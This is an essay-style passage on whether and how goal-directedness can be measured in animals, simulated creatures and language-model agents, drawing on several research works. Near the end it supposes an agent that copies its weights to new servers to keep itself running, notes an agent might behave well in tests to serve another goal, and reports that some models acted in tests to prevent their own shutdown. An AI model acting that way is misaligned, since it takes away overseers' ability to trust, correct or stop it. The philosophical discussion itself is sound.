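Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no score for goal-directedness can be objective, whether it comes from a system's behaviour or its internal workings.

One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. No path is better than any other for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks like the best possible pursuit of it. They grant in a footnote that MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives this mouse a score of 0, which answers the worry that the measure is too generous. But 0 seems too low, because a hungry mouse that searches every corner is looking for cheese, just as Scheffler's knight is looking for the Grail.

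They make a stronger point when they ask how finely we should describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that particular piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger. An experimenter could separate some of these by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but some finer descriptions will always remain untested.

A simulation by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the problem. Reaching any of several neighbouring squares counted as success. As they added more of these squares, the score for the true goal fell, because success became weaker evidence that the system was pursuing that goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest of the squares, which fitted a goal of reaching only those. The goal with the higher score was therefore too narrow.

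Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that when two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is more a practical difficulty than a reason to deny that there is anything to measure. They acknowledge that lacking a measurement of something isn't evidence that it doesn't exist.

They argue that there may be no common sign of a goal inside different systems, because systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different means. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights, but the program did no better than chance.

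The experiment is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were linear and the program was given only their raw weights, not their activity as they ran. Arghal and colleagues recorded the activity in GPT-OSS-20B and used it to reconstruct a rough map of the grid. On average, the map placed the goal less than two squares from its true position. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so the agent may often have been acting sensibly on an inaccurate map. Some of these matches are probably luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

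It is harder to show that the agent *uses* the map. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The agent's choice of move changed only when they did this in all the network's layers at once. Even if the map does guide the agent's moves, that would show only that the agent represents where the goal square is, and we would need other evidence that it is trying to get there.

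Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits somebody's model of it, not a property of the system itself. The best evidence for this may come from Orseau and colleagues. In one of their runs, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the observer allows for agents that change their goals, the path favours classing the triangle as an agent rather than a device by about 700 trillion to one. If the observer assumes that agents never change their goals, the path favours classing it as a device by about a trillion to one.

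Still, although the observer chooses which explanations to compare, anyone can check which of them predicts best. In this case, the explanation that assumes an agent able to change its goal predicts the path far better than either alternative. So for someone who wants a useful measure, the critique is mainly a reason to state the measure's assumptions. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can have practical value. The critique does more damage to the soft definition, which holds that a system's behaviour settles whether it has a goal and what that goal is.

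### Two controllers with the same score

Systems that behave equally well can also be organised very differently. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, describes simulated creatures that evolved in a world of falling blocks. Each creature had to move left and right to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its controller was a network with up to two sensors, two motors and four elements in between. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 separate populations had evolved perfect performance.

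In one of the perfect controllers, signals travel one way, from the sensors to the motors. In another, two of the inner elements also send signals to each other. Albantakis compares them using integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another. This measure, Φ, is roughly the information lost when we divide the system in the way that loses the least. The one-way controller has a Φ of zero, because at least one part receives nothing from the rest. The two linked elements have a Φ above zero.

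On this view, the linked elements form a single entity with its own boundary, whereas the one-way controller is a series of switches that an observer has chosen to group together. Both creatures meet the soft conditions equally well, but Albantakis argues that a system must first exist as a single entity before a goal can matter to it.

Albantakis doesn't claim that the linked elements have their own goals, and thinks such goals would require far more complex mechanisms. The elements also don't meet the hard conditions, because they affect each other's states but don't produce or repair each other as the parts of a cell do. A follower of Nagel could ask why integration should matter. If both creatures catch every small block, perhaps the difference between them concerns experience rather than goals.

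We can't tell from behaviour alone which kind of controller a system has, because a large enough one-way network could in principle perform any task. Behaviour may provide a clue when resources are limited. In a harder version of the game, which required more memory, evolution produced more integrated controllers, probably because they needed fewer elements. In a language model, signals travel one way through the layers to produce each piece of text, which then becomes part of the input for the next. Watching the agent repair the website would not tell us whether this loop makes it a single entity in Albantakis's sense.

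### Who keeps the model running

A language-model agent has an internal program in the broad sense that the model's weights exist before the task and largely determine how the agent does it. But the program doesn't maintain the system that runs it. Technicians replace broken chips, power stations supply electricity, and the company that trained the model decides how many copies to run. The copies are exact, but the model doesn't normally make them itself, as programs in Avida do. The agent therefore fails the hard conditions.

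The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that such systems have no goals of their own. In his view, living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm is given both its target and its environment by somebody else. Pezzulo and Levin draw a similar contrast in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026). From the beginning, an organism has to find energy and maintain itself without anyone supplying its goals. But they define intelligence as the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means, a definition they attribute to William James. They accept that some AI systems have this ability, so in their view a machine can be good at pursuing goals without being autonomous.

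The useless key doesn't fit this contrast well. The user didn't ask the agent to collect it, and presumably no developer wanted it to. Collecting the key doesn't help maintain the model either. So if this is a goal at all, it is neither intrinsic nor deliberately set from outside. Jaeger could reply that the developers supplied it by accident when they chose the training text. But parents supply many of their children's goals in much the same way, and we don't usually conclude that those goals aren't the children's own.

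An agent might also come to do more of its own upkeep. For example, it might repair websites for money, rent its own servers and copy its weights to a new server whenever an old one was about to fail. Bogdan could probably accept that it was maintaining and replicating itself. Mossio and Bich probably could not, because it would rent its hardware instead of making it. Even a tapeworm builds its own body, using food that its host has digested.

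A different response is that a definition should serve the question we are asking. People who ask whether an AI agent has a goal mostly want to know what it will do, especially in situations nobody has tried yet. For them, a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour in new situations by working out what would best achieve that goal, even if the system depends on others for its electricity.

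That seems right but incomplete, and it doesn't by itself justify returning to the soft definition. An agent's past behaviour may fit several goals that call for different behaviour only in a new situation, as reaching the goal square and collecting the key did once there was no door. An agent could also behave well during a test because doing so served some other goal. To predict what it will do later, we may have to look inside it for represented goals, though not for self-maintenance.

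Knowing whether a system maintains itself does help to predict what it will do when its supplies run low. When *E. coli* runs short of glucose, it starts to digest lactose. An agent halfway through repairing the website stops if its server loses power, although some models have acted in tests to prevent their own shutdown.
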